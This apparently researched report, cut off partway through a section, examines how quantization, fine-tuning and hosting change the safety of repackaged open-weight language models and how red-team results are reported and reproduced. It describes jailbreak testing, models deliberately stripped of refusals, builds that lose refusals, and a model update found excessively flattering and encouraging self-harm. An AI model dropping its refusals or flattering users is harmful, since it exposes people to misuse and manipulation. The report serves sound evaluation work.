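# Safety Tests of Repackaged Open-Weight AI Models: Who Checks the Results and How Independent Reproduction Works

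## Repackaged open-weight models and their published safety results

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Well-known examples are large language models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and the main place to get them is Hugging Face, a website that hosts model files. Many of the files there come from repackagers, people other than the original developer who change a model and publish their version. They may compress the model so that it runs on a laptop, train it further for a particular job, merge it with another model, or remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Some repackagers also test the safety of their version by sending it harmful requests, and they publish the number of harmful answers on the model card, the document that accompanies the files. The developer ran its own safety tests on different files,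 so the repackager's count may be the only one for the version a user downloads.

Repackagers account for a large share of model downloads. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed records of about 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 and described a new layer of intermediaries between developers and users. Three groups that mostly convert models into more efficient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Among the most popular models, compressed versions rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025.

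### From developer to user

skyuu72's *Llama-Quantara-Sentinel-8B*, a small release from 2026, went through most of the usual steps. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. Cisco turned it into Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model for computer-security work. A Hugging Face user then trained Cisco's model on 12,586 synthetic examples to make an assistant for people who defend computer systems. According to its model card, the project cost under $200. Finally, skyuu72 compressed the result and published it in several sizes, the smallest a 4.9 GB file that fits on a home computer.

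Fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on new data, deliberately changes the model's parameters to give it a new skill or style, but may unintentionally weaken the developer's safety training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations can download fine-tuned models from public sites without repeating that safety training. Many such models are available. Four small base models alone had about 2,700 tagged derivatives.

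Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. It involves no retraining and is not normally intended to change the model's behaviour, but it slightly alters most of the parameters. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) complains that the industry treats this step as irrelevant to safety, applying developers' evaluations of the full-precision model to the compressed version and rarely rechecking them. Ferrara holds that an evaluation is valid only for the exact artifact tested. Even a label such as "4-bit" does not identify that artifact, because in the cases Ferrara examined the nominal precision misstated the actual degree of compression by a factor of three to 14. The useful unit for evaluation is therefore the build, one particular downloadable version identified by its exact files.

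Some changes happen outside the weights. Earlier builds of skyuu72's assistant used the wrong chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's. As a result, the model could not stop generating and wrote both sides of the conversation.

A user without a suitable computer can rent the model from a hosting company and send it requests over the internet. The host may change much about the service even if it leaves the weights alone. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025. Of the 29 hosts they sampled, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. They note that compression, input length limits and safety filters can differ between hosts offering a model under the same name, and they argue that a customer is using a particular host's service at a particular time. They measured price, speed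 and reliability but not refusals, so their study gives a reason to expect safety differences between hosts but does not show any.

*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, by the Kimi team at Moonshot AI, reports widespread differences between third-party hosts of the Kimi models and the company's own service. It traces a significant portion of the cases the company investigated to wrong decoding parameters, the settings that govern how a model picks each next word. *Token Arena* (2026) describes a test for such differences. The tester sends 1,024 fixed prompts to the host and to the developer's own service, compares the probabilities that each assigns to the next piece of text, and converts the gap into a score with a maximum of 100. A score below 95 gets the flag "quantized or modified".

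With so many parties involved, it is hard to say who is responsible for a harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the stages of modification often cross jurisdictions, and that a single actor at any stage can introduce harmful behaviour.

### How a red-team test produces a number

Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully to measure how easily it does. Suppose a repackager compresses an eight-billion-parameter chat model to 4 bits and publishes it with one line about safety on the card, reporting zero harmful answers to 520 red-team prompts. The model and the repackager are invented, but 520 is the actual size of AdvBench, a public set of short harmful instructions on malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation. AdvBench is the oldest of the thirteen collections that *Refusal Evaluation in Coding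 LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out what lies behind a line like that. The tester has a set of prompts $P_1, \dots, P_n$. The model $L$ answers each of them under some configuration $\phi$, which includes the temperature (how much randomness enters the choice of words), the maximum length of an answer and the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message. A judge $J$ then looks at each answer together with its prompt and returns 1 for harmful or 0 for not. The attack success rate is the share of ones. With one answer per prompt,

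$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(P_i;\phi);\,P_i\big).$$

For the invented card, $n$ is 520, every term is 0, and the rate is 0%. A run in which the judge finds no harmful answer is a clean result. The line on the card gives $n$ and the total but not $\phi$ or $J$.

Users of a downloaded model can delete its system prompt in seconds, so a safety score obtained with one in place may not describe the model they end up running. skyuu72 tested the 4-bit build of the security assistant on 46 red-team prompts, both with and without the system prompt. The build gave no harmful answers in either case.

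The judge can be a person, a program that searches for phrases typical of a refusal, or another language model. Different judges can produce different refusal rates for the same model. When skyuu72 put the 46 prompts to Cisco's original model, the phrase-searching program counted 71.7% of the answers as refusals and a language-model judge counted 91.3%, a difference of nine answers.

Testers can also count results in different ways. Some sample many answers to each prompt and score only the most harmful one, so a model that gives a harmful answer one time in fifty can be counted as failing that prompt. Others drop prompts from the total. The testing firm Superagent, whose study appears in Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), excluded three prompts that Kimi's provider had blocked before they reached the model, because it did not want to count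 a filter's block as the model's refusal. That rule is defensible, but a tester interested in the whole service would reasonably count those blocks as refusals.

### Who publishes such numbers

Safety results for open-weight models come from five kinds of publisher. The last column below is an inference from each publisher's position, not evidence that any of them has skewed a result.

| Publisher | Well placed to know | Poorly placed to know | Might want the number to be |
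|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, safety training, earlier versions | What repackagers and hosts change later | Low, to justify the release |
| Tester working for the developer | A pre-release version, with the developer's help | Whether the released build matches it | Credible, but tolerable to a client who may hire again |
| Tester nobody commissioned | The released build, as any downloader has it | Training data and unpublished tests | High, if it sells protection or needs attention |
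| Repackager | The exact changes and the exact files | What the developer's safety training covered | Low, to attract users; high, if the selling point is a model that never refuses |
| Host | Its own settings and filters | How the same weights behave elsewhere | Low for models it rents out |

Developers often publish their own test results and those of outside testers in one document. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's own tests of its open-weight model Inkling and tests by four outside organisations that were given early access: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research for loss of control. The post identifies who tested what, which many releases do not, but it presents the testers' findings as summarised by the company.

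A developer and a tester it did not commission can also measure different things about the same model. OpenAI released the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which are fine-tuned open-weight models, to sort content according to a written policy. OpenAI advises against using them as chatbots, but its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* covers tests of that use because anyone with the weights can use them that way. Cisco, which sells security products, attacked the same models with single prompts and longer conversations in *how safe are gpt oss safeguard models*. It tested them without filters or other controls, and warned that a deployment with such controls would typically carry less risk.

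VESSL AI's *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, the card for a compressed version of a Moonshot model, clearly states that VESSL AI is responsible for the quantization and the evaluation, and it attributes the model and its capabilities to Moonshot. However, Moonshot's own card appears underneath, so a hurried reader could easily credit one company's results to the other's version.

Hosts are the hardest to classify. Microsoft publishes attack success rates for models in its catalogue, and its *model benchmarks* page says the test uses plain harmful requests, with no attack technique and with Microsoft's content filters off. Those scores describe the model more than the service. They also cover only some of the catalogue, and Microsoft's *safety evaluations transparency note* says Microsoft has not evaluated the open models from Hugging Face. Ubicloud, a cloud company, paid for and published Superagent's study,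 but the endpoints tested belonged to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Together.ai, so the scores do not describe Ubicloud's service.

### Three questions in one

People who ask whether the invented card "can be trusted" may doubt that the repackager ran the test as described. They may accept that it did but wonder whether someone else would get the same number. Or they may accept the number but doubt that it means the model is safe.

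The one-line card includes no records that would help resolve the first doubt, whereas skyuu72 published the prompts, the test code, a checksum of the system prompt and every answer. The 46 refusals average about 220 characters, so a reader can check in a few minutes whether the judge classified them all correctly. Someone could still fabricate the answers, and only a new run on the same build would expose that.

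The second doubt concerns chance and undisclosed settings. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), an outside test of several open-weight models, opens with a disclaimer that variation in the judge, the attacks and the environment may have produced both false alarms and misses. skyuu72 expects an exact match only for the uncompressed model at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next word. For the 4-bit build at its normal temperature, skyuu72 expects only the same passes and fails, possibly with different wording.

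More careful testing of the same kind does not resolve the third doubt. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish reliability, which concerns sampling variation, from validity, which concerns whether the instrument measures what it is supposed to. Their example is a tester who defines a harmful answer as one containing the word "hibiscus". Different teams could apply this precise definition with perfect agreement, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety. AdvBench is far better than that, but it is still an easy test. According to Young and Moody, its creators found that models with safety training refuse the bare prompts nearly 100% of the time, and that failures begin when an attacker adds specially constructed text. One practitioner in the interview study *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also described many AdvBench prompts as superficial variations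 on each other, so the 520 prompts amount to fewer than 520 separate checks.

So the invented card, if accurate, supports the claim that compression did not break the model's refusal of blunt requests, but not the claim that the model is hard to misuse. Good results under much heavier attack are also limited evidence of safety. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI estimates that an attacker would need more than $14,000 to find a general way past the strongest models it tested, but adds, "That is not a certificate of safety." Anyone can also fine-tune the refusals out of an open-weight model, as Thinking Machines concedes about its own. A refusal rate therefore describes the build as published and is little evidence of what a hostile user can turn it into.

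A repackager's published safety result can be correct even if the repackager never ran the test. If the repackager made up a score of zero on AdvBench, an honest outsider might well confirm it, because any model whose safety training survived scores roughly zero. This hardly matters to a user choosing that model, since the number is right, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to trust the repackager's next model card.

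### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

A second test can be a repetition, a reproduction or a replication. In a repetition, the same team runs the test again with the same setup, which is how *Artifact Review and Badging*, from ACM, the main professional society for computing, defines repeatability. In a reproduction, a different team reruns the same test on the same build with the same prompts and scoring. In a replication, a different team tests the same claim with its own prompts or method. ACM used "reproduction" and "replication" the other way round until 2020, when it swapped them to match other sciences, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records. Older computing papers may therefore use "replicated" for what is now called "reproduced". The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) makes nearly the same distinction, with reproducibility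 involving the original data and code and replicability involving new data.

A reproduction of the invented card's result would run the same 520 AdvBench prompts on the same 4-bit file, with the repackager's settings and judge, to check whether the count is still zero. This would address the first two doubts. A replication might use different harmful requests, or the same requests in other languages, which would address the third. Even if the replication found twenty harmful answers, the repackager's count could still be correct.

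Open weights make independent reproduction possible. A closed model runs only on its owner's computers, and the owner can change it at any time. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, that outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and that OpenAI then restored the earlier version. Outsiders can no longer rerun tests on the withdrawn version. OpenAI cannot withdraw its open-weight gpt-oss-120b from circulation in this way; the model is downloaded over three million times a month. Casper and colleagues count this permanence as a risk, since a dangerous model stays in circulation, but it also lets a tester load exactly the files that another tester used years earlier.

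The advantage covers only the model. A hosted copy of an open-weight model can change as easily as a closed one, because the host controls the settings and can swap the files. Prompts and test code help only if the tester releases them, and the National Academies list nonpublic data and code among the obstacles to reproduction across the sciences. The model used as a judge can also change. skyuu72 scored the security assistant's answers with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a closed Google model, for about two cents per run. If Google alters or retires that model, anyone will still be able to regenerate the answers from the 4-bit file, but they may not be able to reproduce the scores.

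## What surveys of model documentation show

The details an outsider needs to rerun a safety test on a repackaged model would usually be on its model card. Researchers have surveyed large numbers of model cards, but mostly by searching for keywords or checking whether a topic came up. These methods are therefore better for counting cards that mention safety than cards that report a test.

### Cards that mention safety

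*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card and 425 (85.0%) had an explicit licence. The researchers found what they call safety-specific fields for 376 (75.2%) and an acceptable use policy, which lists uses the developer forbids, for 106 (21.2%).

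The 75.2% is weaker evidence than it looks. The only measure of safety content the researchers describe is a search for keywords in twelve risk categories, which they drew from guidance by NIST, the US standards agency. Many of the keywords are ordinary words. "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and "synthetic" counts towards obscene and abusive content. A card with the sentence "We used synthetic data to improve coding capabilities" would therefore count towards three risk categories, although the sentence contains no safety information. This may be why information security (288 models) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (256 models) were the two most common topics. The invented card's line about zero harmful answers to 520 red-team prompts is an actual test result, but it would match at most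 one keyword, "harm", and only if the search matches that word inside "harmful".

Chae and colleagues do not treat a keyword as proof of a test. They found that safety sections often give only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing a test protocol or any observed failures. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a similar pattern in 100 Hugging Face model cards. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but while the cards often mentioned safety evaluation, they rarely covered it in depth.

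The figure is much lower for a dedicated safety entry. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 Hugging Face models and records which fields have content in an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of what a model consists of. The safety risk assessment field had content for 9,555 models, or 9.8%. That figure could be too low, because the survey found no models with a stated intended use, which model cards commonly include. This suggests that the extraction method missed some of the cards' contents.

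Among the most popular models, popularity is a poor guide to documentation. Chae and colleagues examined 500 very popular models and found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords in their cards. The developer mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards had many such keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. But *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared popular models with unpopular ones and found a median card length of 451 words for the popular models and roughly 230 to 240 for the unpopular ones. Across the whole site, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 67% of models had a card. The top 500 are therefore probably better documented than the models small repackagers publish.

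### A safety card for each release

A safety statement on a repackager's card may also describe a different model. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) notes that cards for derivative models often extend the original model's card, and gives a compressed version of Llama 2 as an example. A keyword search of such a card would attribute the developer's safety wording to the repackager, even if nobody had tested the compressed files.

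Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that describes the safety properties of one specific release. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model would have to update or replace the card with new evaluations, and could refer to the original card but not copy it verbatim. They recommend at least a spot check of key safety scenarios after fine-tuning.

One section of the card covers observed behaviour in five situations: a direct harmful request, a paraphrased request, a request framed as role-play or fiction, a conversation that escalates over several turns, and a jailbreak attempt (a prompt designed to get around refusals). The publisher describes what the model did in each and gives the size of the test set, the type of judge and the date. The publisher can also tick boxes to show that it compared the model with its base model or checked for a loss of safety.

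For the invented 4-bit model, this would clearly improve on a single line. The repackager would have to name the judge, and the empty rows would show that the repackager had tried only direct requests. But an outsider still could not reproduce the count from the card alone, because it has no entry for the test's temperature or system prompt.

Two other choices limit the card's usefulness for repackaged models. Its list of changes that call for a new safety evaluation includes merging, alignment retraining and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), but not quantization. The general rule about redistributed models would cover a quantized build, but a repackager who considers quantization harmless could easily overlook that rule. The card also makes numerical benchmark results optional. Chae and colleagues put a model's origins first because they believe nobody can fully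 understand its safety without knowing which other models shaped it. That makes sense for a company choosing a model to build on, but a user deciding whether to run a particular build would learn more from test results on that build.

### A census of fine-tuned models

*Safety Direction Adapter* looked specifically at derivatives. Its census began with four base models of one to two billion parameters, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen families, which had the most fine-tuned versions in a Hugging Face snapshot of 7 January 2026. It collected 2,688 fine-tuned models and adapters (small add-on files that modify a model) tagged as derivatives of these four, then kept the 1,298 whose cards contained words related to fine-tuning or safety.

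The researchers used a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to assess the remaining cards. It answered yes or no to whether each card explicitly documented the fine-tuning task, the method, the training dataset, and any safety-related intent or measures. The researchers repeated the procedure for derivatives of two larger models.

| | Four small models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
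| Derivatives found | 2,688 | 3,353 | 132 |
| Cards kept | 1,298 | 2,322 | 114 |
| Task documented | 1,067 | 1,878 | 101 |
| Method documented | 1,060 | 2,085 | 105 |
| Dataset documented | 362 | 815 | 57 |
| Safety intent or measures documented | 147 | 324 | 12 |

For the small models, 11% of the model cards kept got a "yes" on safety, or about 5% of all the derivatives found. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 14% and 10%. Publishers usually explained how they had changed a model but seldom mentioned how the changes might have affected its safety.

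The share with test results is probably smaller still, since a card could count as a "yes" if it described a safety dataset, recommended human oversight, or even said that the model no longer refuses. In the researchers' list of models chosen for closer study, two models with their refusals deliberately removed have a "Yes" under safety because their cards disclose the removal.

The census is an imperfect measure of documentation. The researchers ran it to find well-documented models to test, and their judge was small, so it will have misread some cards. They also left out quantized and merged models, so the census would not have included the invented 4-bit build. *Learning From the Best* recommends that cards for quantized models state the compression method, the base model and the expected trade-off between efficiency and quality, but it does not include safety in that list.

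### Missing counts and settings

Large developers have far more resources than a typical repackager, but they often omit basic numbers too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published about their models between 2023 and 2025. Only one result in the nine documents gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and only two of the documents, on Llama 2 and Llama 3, concern open-weight models. Still, the invented card's "zero out of 520" gives both numbers, unlike nearly every result in those documents.

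Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's card for Claude 2, one of the nine documents, reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of those were harmful. If the harmful responses all came from the four flagged prompts, there were between four and 20 of them, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. Kaur argues that the rate per response matters more for deployment, since responses are what users receive. Kaur's proposed reporting template therefore includes the number of responses per prompt and requires both counts to use the same unit.

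Settings are missing even more often. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds, including safety benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the collected records lacked at least one item from the minimum needed to rerun the test. For most benchmarks, that minimum was only the temperature and the maximum answer length. Some testers may have published their settings in places the collection did not cover. Even so, the check was lenient, because it did not require the random seed or the hardware.

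Reuel and colleagues had reports from both the developer and a third party for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' reports included none of the basic settings, while the third parties' reports included an average of 16.6% of them.

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation approaches that account for the extra risks of releasing weights. They then reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026 against these approaches. One family met all four, and most met none. The review measured developers against the researchers' own proposals, so a low score does not mean that a developer did no safety testing. The results do suggest that a repackager often starts from a model whose original evaluation was not designed to account for modification by third parties.

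### Who reports the results

Outsiders publish a large share of the evaluations of well-known models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) covers 248 sources that appeared after the models' release and reported on matters such as bias and harmful content. Third parties produced 211 of them, developers reporting only on their own models produced 17, and developers reporting on both their own and competitors' models produced 20. Reuel and colleagues also found more independent reporting on safety than in other areas. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 12.5% on general benchmarks and 15.1% on benchmarks of AI agents.

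These figures are reassuring about major models but not about repackaged ones. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* excludes models fine-tuned for particular uses, which make up much of what repackagers publish. The collection that Reuel and colleagues assembled over-represents the largest models, and its 5,816 models are a tiny fraction of the more than two million on Hugging Face. Third-party reports also rarely provide a second opinion, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark in that collection.

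### Whether the results are right

Reading documents cannot establish whether the reported results are correct, no matter how much of a card is filled in. A missing result also doesn't mean that nobody ran a test, since a publisher may have run one and disliked the result. Chae and colleagues accept that publishers have an incentive to disclose selectively, and they suggest supplementing their safety card with third-party audits and checks by the hosting platform.

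Comparing reports from different parties can at least reveal disagreements. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model. In 94 (52%), the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of these gaps could be chance, since the threshold ignores sampling variation. Others could reflect different settings, in which case both scores might be right. The missing settings make it hard to tell which explanation applies.

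*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) studies models altered to weaken their refusals. It combines a large survey of repositories with a small test that involved downloading and running models. The survey searched Hugging Face for repositories whose names, tags or cards contained terms such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "unfiltered". After filtering out other kinds of model, it had 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025, with about 43 million recorded downloads. The 20 most-downloaded accounts received 86% of those downloads. Casper and colleagues also put the number of models with weakened refusals in the thousands.

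The count of 8,608 repositories is based on their labels. The search terms included "roleplay", which also describes many models made for interactive fiction, and the selection rules kept ambiguous cases, so some of the models may refuse harmful requests as often as the originals. The search would also have missed altered models whose publishers did not advertise the change. The repositories are not all distinct models either. One account, mradermacher, hosted 1,593 of them, and the study describes the busiest accounts as individuals or small groups who routinely convert and host models.

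The study tested 20 of the altered models and five unmodified ones with 50 prompts written for the purpose. The altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models, so the labels were broadly accurate in this sample. The study chose one altered model per family and favoured large and recent ones that appeared to have been altered. Because this was not a random sample, the 80.0% figure cannot be applied to all 8,608 repositories, more than 99% of which were not tested.

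## How quantization and fine-tuning change measured safety

If a repackaged model has no safety test of its own, users may rely on the developer's results for the original model. Whether those results still apply depends on what the repackager changed. Before-and-after comparisons suggest that 8-bit quantization has little effect on how often a model refuses harmful requests. The effect of 4-bit quantization ranges from none to the loss of most refusals, depending on the model and the method. Fine-tuning weakens refusals often enough that a fine-tuned model needs its own test, even if the training data was harmless.

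### How rounding can change a refusal

A model's parameters are decimal numbers. In one common form of 4-bit quantization, software splits them into small groups, often of 64, and finds the smallest number $a$ and the largest number $b$ in each group. It places 16 evenly spaced levels from $a$ to $b$ and replaces every parameter with the nearest level. With $k$ bits, the distance between levels is

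$$s = \frac{b-a}{2^k-1},$$

so no parameter moves by more than $s/2$. If a group runs from −0.30 to 0.30, the 4-bit levels are 0.04 apart, and a parameter of 0.13 becomes 0.14. With 8 bits there are 256 levels, and the largest possible error is 17 times smaller.

A chat model writes by scoring every possible next word and picking one of the highest. Rounding errors from quantization shift these scores slightly, which rarely matters when one word is far ahead. But whether a model refuses depends largely on its first few words, and the scores for refusing and answering can be close. If a harmful request leaves "I can't" only just ahead of "Here is", a small shift can reverse the order, and the rest of the response usually follows from its opening. The same kind of shift can also turn a borderline answer into a refusal.

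Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured how quantization changes safety behaviour in three models with three to four billion parameters. One test supplied the first words of a compliant answer and let the model continue, which made close calls common. Even the 8-bit builds matched the original's answer word for word on only 7% to 35% of prompts, and the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. Shifts in each direction nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful answers hardly changed.

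Ordinary quality scores are less sensitive to such shifts. A summary that opens with different words is usually just as good, and a model that assigns a high probability to a multiple-choice answer will still pick it. Quantization methods may also preserve quality better than safety. Many use a small sample of text to decide which parameters to store most precisely, and Ferrara points out that developers choose this sample to preserve capability.

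Kaya found a net change at 4 bits in two of three models, and no clear change in the third. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, while a 4-bit build complied with 34.8%. The 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become stricter in general. Qwen2.5 3B changed in the opposite direction. When the test supplied the first words of a compliant answer, the original continued into harmful content on 18.0% of prompts and the 4-bit build on 24.2%, according to a model judge. Based on human labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points).

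Kaya then checked whether any errors as large as the rounding errors would have had these effects. Random errors of that size had an average effect close to zero. Reversing the sign of the rounding errors reversed the effect, and doubling or halving them changed it roughly in proportion. The effect therefore came from the particular pattern of errors that the quantization method produced in that model. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, produces a different pattern and changed neither Llama nor Qwen2.5.

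### When quality scores hold but refusals fall

Repackagers and companies often check a quantized model's quality first and its safety later, if at all. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether good quality scores can justify skipping the safety test. The study covers six models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, the largest with about seven billion parameters. Kadadekar tested each model in up to nine formats. The 51 combinations of model and format included one baseline per model and 45 compressed builds.

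Most of the formats belong to GGUF, the file type used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. The first number in their names, such as Q8_0 and Q2_K, is the nominal number of bits. The other two, AWQ and GPTQ, are methods of making 4-bit models, mainly for graphics cards.

The quality test had 735 prompts per build, covering summaries, question answering, coding, creative writing, classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions. Its main scores measured coherence and similarity to a reference answer, both in meaning (BERTScore) and in wording (ROUGE-L). The safety test had 468 prompts, including harmful requests from AdvBench (the source of the invented card's 520 prompts), jailbreak attempts, questions that invite common misconceptions, and questions that test for social bias.

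Kadadekar calls a build "hidden-danger" if its quality fell by no more than two percentage points, or rose, while its refusals fell by at least ten points. Nine builds met this definition, and seven of them used AWQ or GPTQ. A tenth build just missed it because its quality fell by 2.12 points.

The GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B was the most extreme case, with its refusal rate falling by 68.18 points while its BERTScore rose by 8.49. The refusal changes Kadadekar reports for the ten builds are all consistent with a total of 220 prompts, in which case this build would have refused 150 fewer than the original. Quantization is unlikely to improve a model, so the higher BERTScore probably reflects a change in style. Someone comparing the two only by BERTScore would still have preferred the compressed build.

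The table compares the formats. Some of the builds Kadadekar rejected had lost both quality and safety, such as the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which a quality check would have caught.

| Format | Builds | Hidden-danger | Rejected | Largest change in refusal rate, by model judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
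| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.36 |

The number of bits explains only part of the gap between Q4_K_M and the other two 4-bit formats. Q4_K_M stores some parameters more precisely and averages about 5.0 bits per parameter in Kaya's builds, compared with 4.5 for AWQ and GPTQ. But Kaya made a different build of Qwen2.5 3B with 5.0 bits per parameter that did become more likely to continue harmful answers.

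Software differences could also explain some of the gap. Kadadekar ran the GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ builds with three different programs but compared each model's builds with a single baseline. If one program formatted the conversation differently, that alone could have changed the refusal rate, regardless of rounding. Running the uncompressed model in all three programs would show whether it did.

The results also depend on the scoring method. The model judge's labels showed no change above 51.36 points in any GPTQ build, so the 68.18 figure presumably comes from the program that searched for refusal phrases. Both figures are very large, but in one of the milder cases the choice of scorer decides the classification. A Q3_K_S build of Llama 3.2 1B counts as hidden-danger because its refusals fell by 13.64 points, but the judge's labels showed no change above 8.18 points in any Q3_K_S build. Kadadekar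 had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers, but no human checked the labels. The two models' labels matched on 89.9% of those answers, and Kadadekar reports that the classification of all ten builds stayed the same.

Kadadekar also looked for a shortcut that might identify dangerous builds better than quality scores. Four measurements of the models' internal workings failed to separate them from the rest. A simpler check, based on how much the wording and length of a build's refusals had changed, flagged all ten dangerous builds and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed builds. But Kadadekar tuned the check on these same builds, so it may do worse on others.

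These results show that a build with good quality scores can still be unsafe. But they come from small models, single English prompts and fixed settings, so they are a poor basis for estimating how many of the AWQ and GPTQ builds on Hugging Face no longer refuse harmful requests.

### How far other experiments agree

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, compared quantization with two other kinds of compression: pruning, which deletes parameters, and distillation. Across 17 compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they found practically no relationship between how much performance and how much safety a model retained (a rank correlation of −0.04). Only six of the 17 were quantized, so the correlation mostly describes the other methods.

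One of those six, a GPTQ build of Llama 3.1 8B, resembles Kadadekar's hidden-danger builds. It kept 99.9% of the original's performance on knowledge tests and refused plain requests for help with misuse slightly more often than the original did, but its score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 86.97 to 37.00. A repackager who tested only plain requests, as on the invented card, would have missed that drop.

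The size of that drop needs confirmation. von Rad and colleagues compared their jailbreak classifier with human labels on 13 answers, and it agreed on only 61.5% of them. It sometimes mistook refusals in unusual formats for harmful answers, and the reverse. The published safety scores also include 86.97 for three results and 77.85 for three others, although these come from different models or sets of prompts, so the repeated scores could be a copying error.

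In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five language experts rated the answers that versions of Llama 3.1 8B gave to 1,067 questions. They judged 7.36% of the original model's answers unsafe, compared with 7.77% for a 4-bit build made with a method called QUIK and 13.45% for a 2-bit build made with another method. In a wider comparison scored by an AI model, QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral 7B. With the AWQ method, Mistral's share of safe answers fell by less than two percentage points.

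Some 4-bit builds in these studies keep their refusals and others don't, but the results conflict on which method is safe. The clearest conflict is over Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of this model refused 21 to 23 points less often than the original. Kaya's standard 4-bit build complied with jailbreaks less often than the original, but Kaya's AWQ build did not show that drop. The two studies used different prompts and quantization software, and either difference could explain the conflict. A user who sees "Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ, 4-bit" on a model card can't tell from the label which result applies.

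### Larger models and smaller changes

The models above have at most eight billion parameters. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) tested much larger ones: Qwen3.6 27B at eight levels of precision, Gemma 4 31B at six, and Bonsai 27B, which another company trained from Qwen to work with one bit per parameter. Ferrara mainly measured bias. In the most informative test, the model had to continue an article that opened with a stereotype, and a judge recorded whether it endorsed the stereotype or challenged, corrected or declined it.

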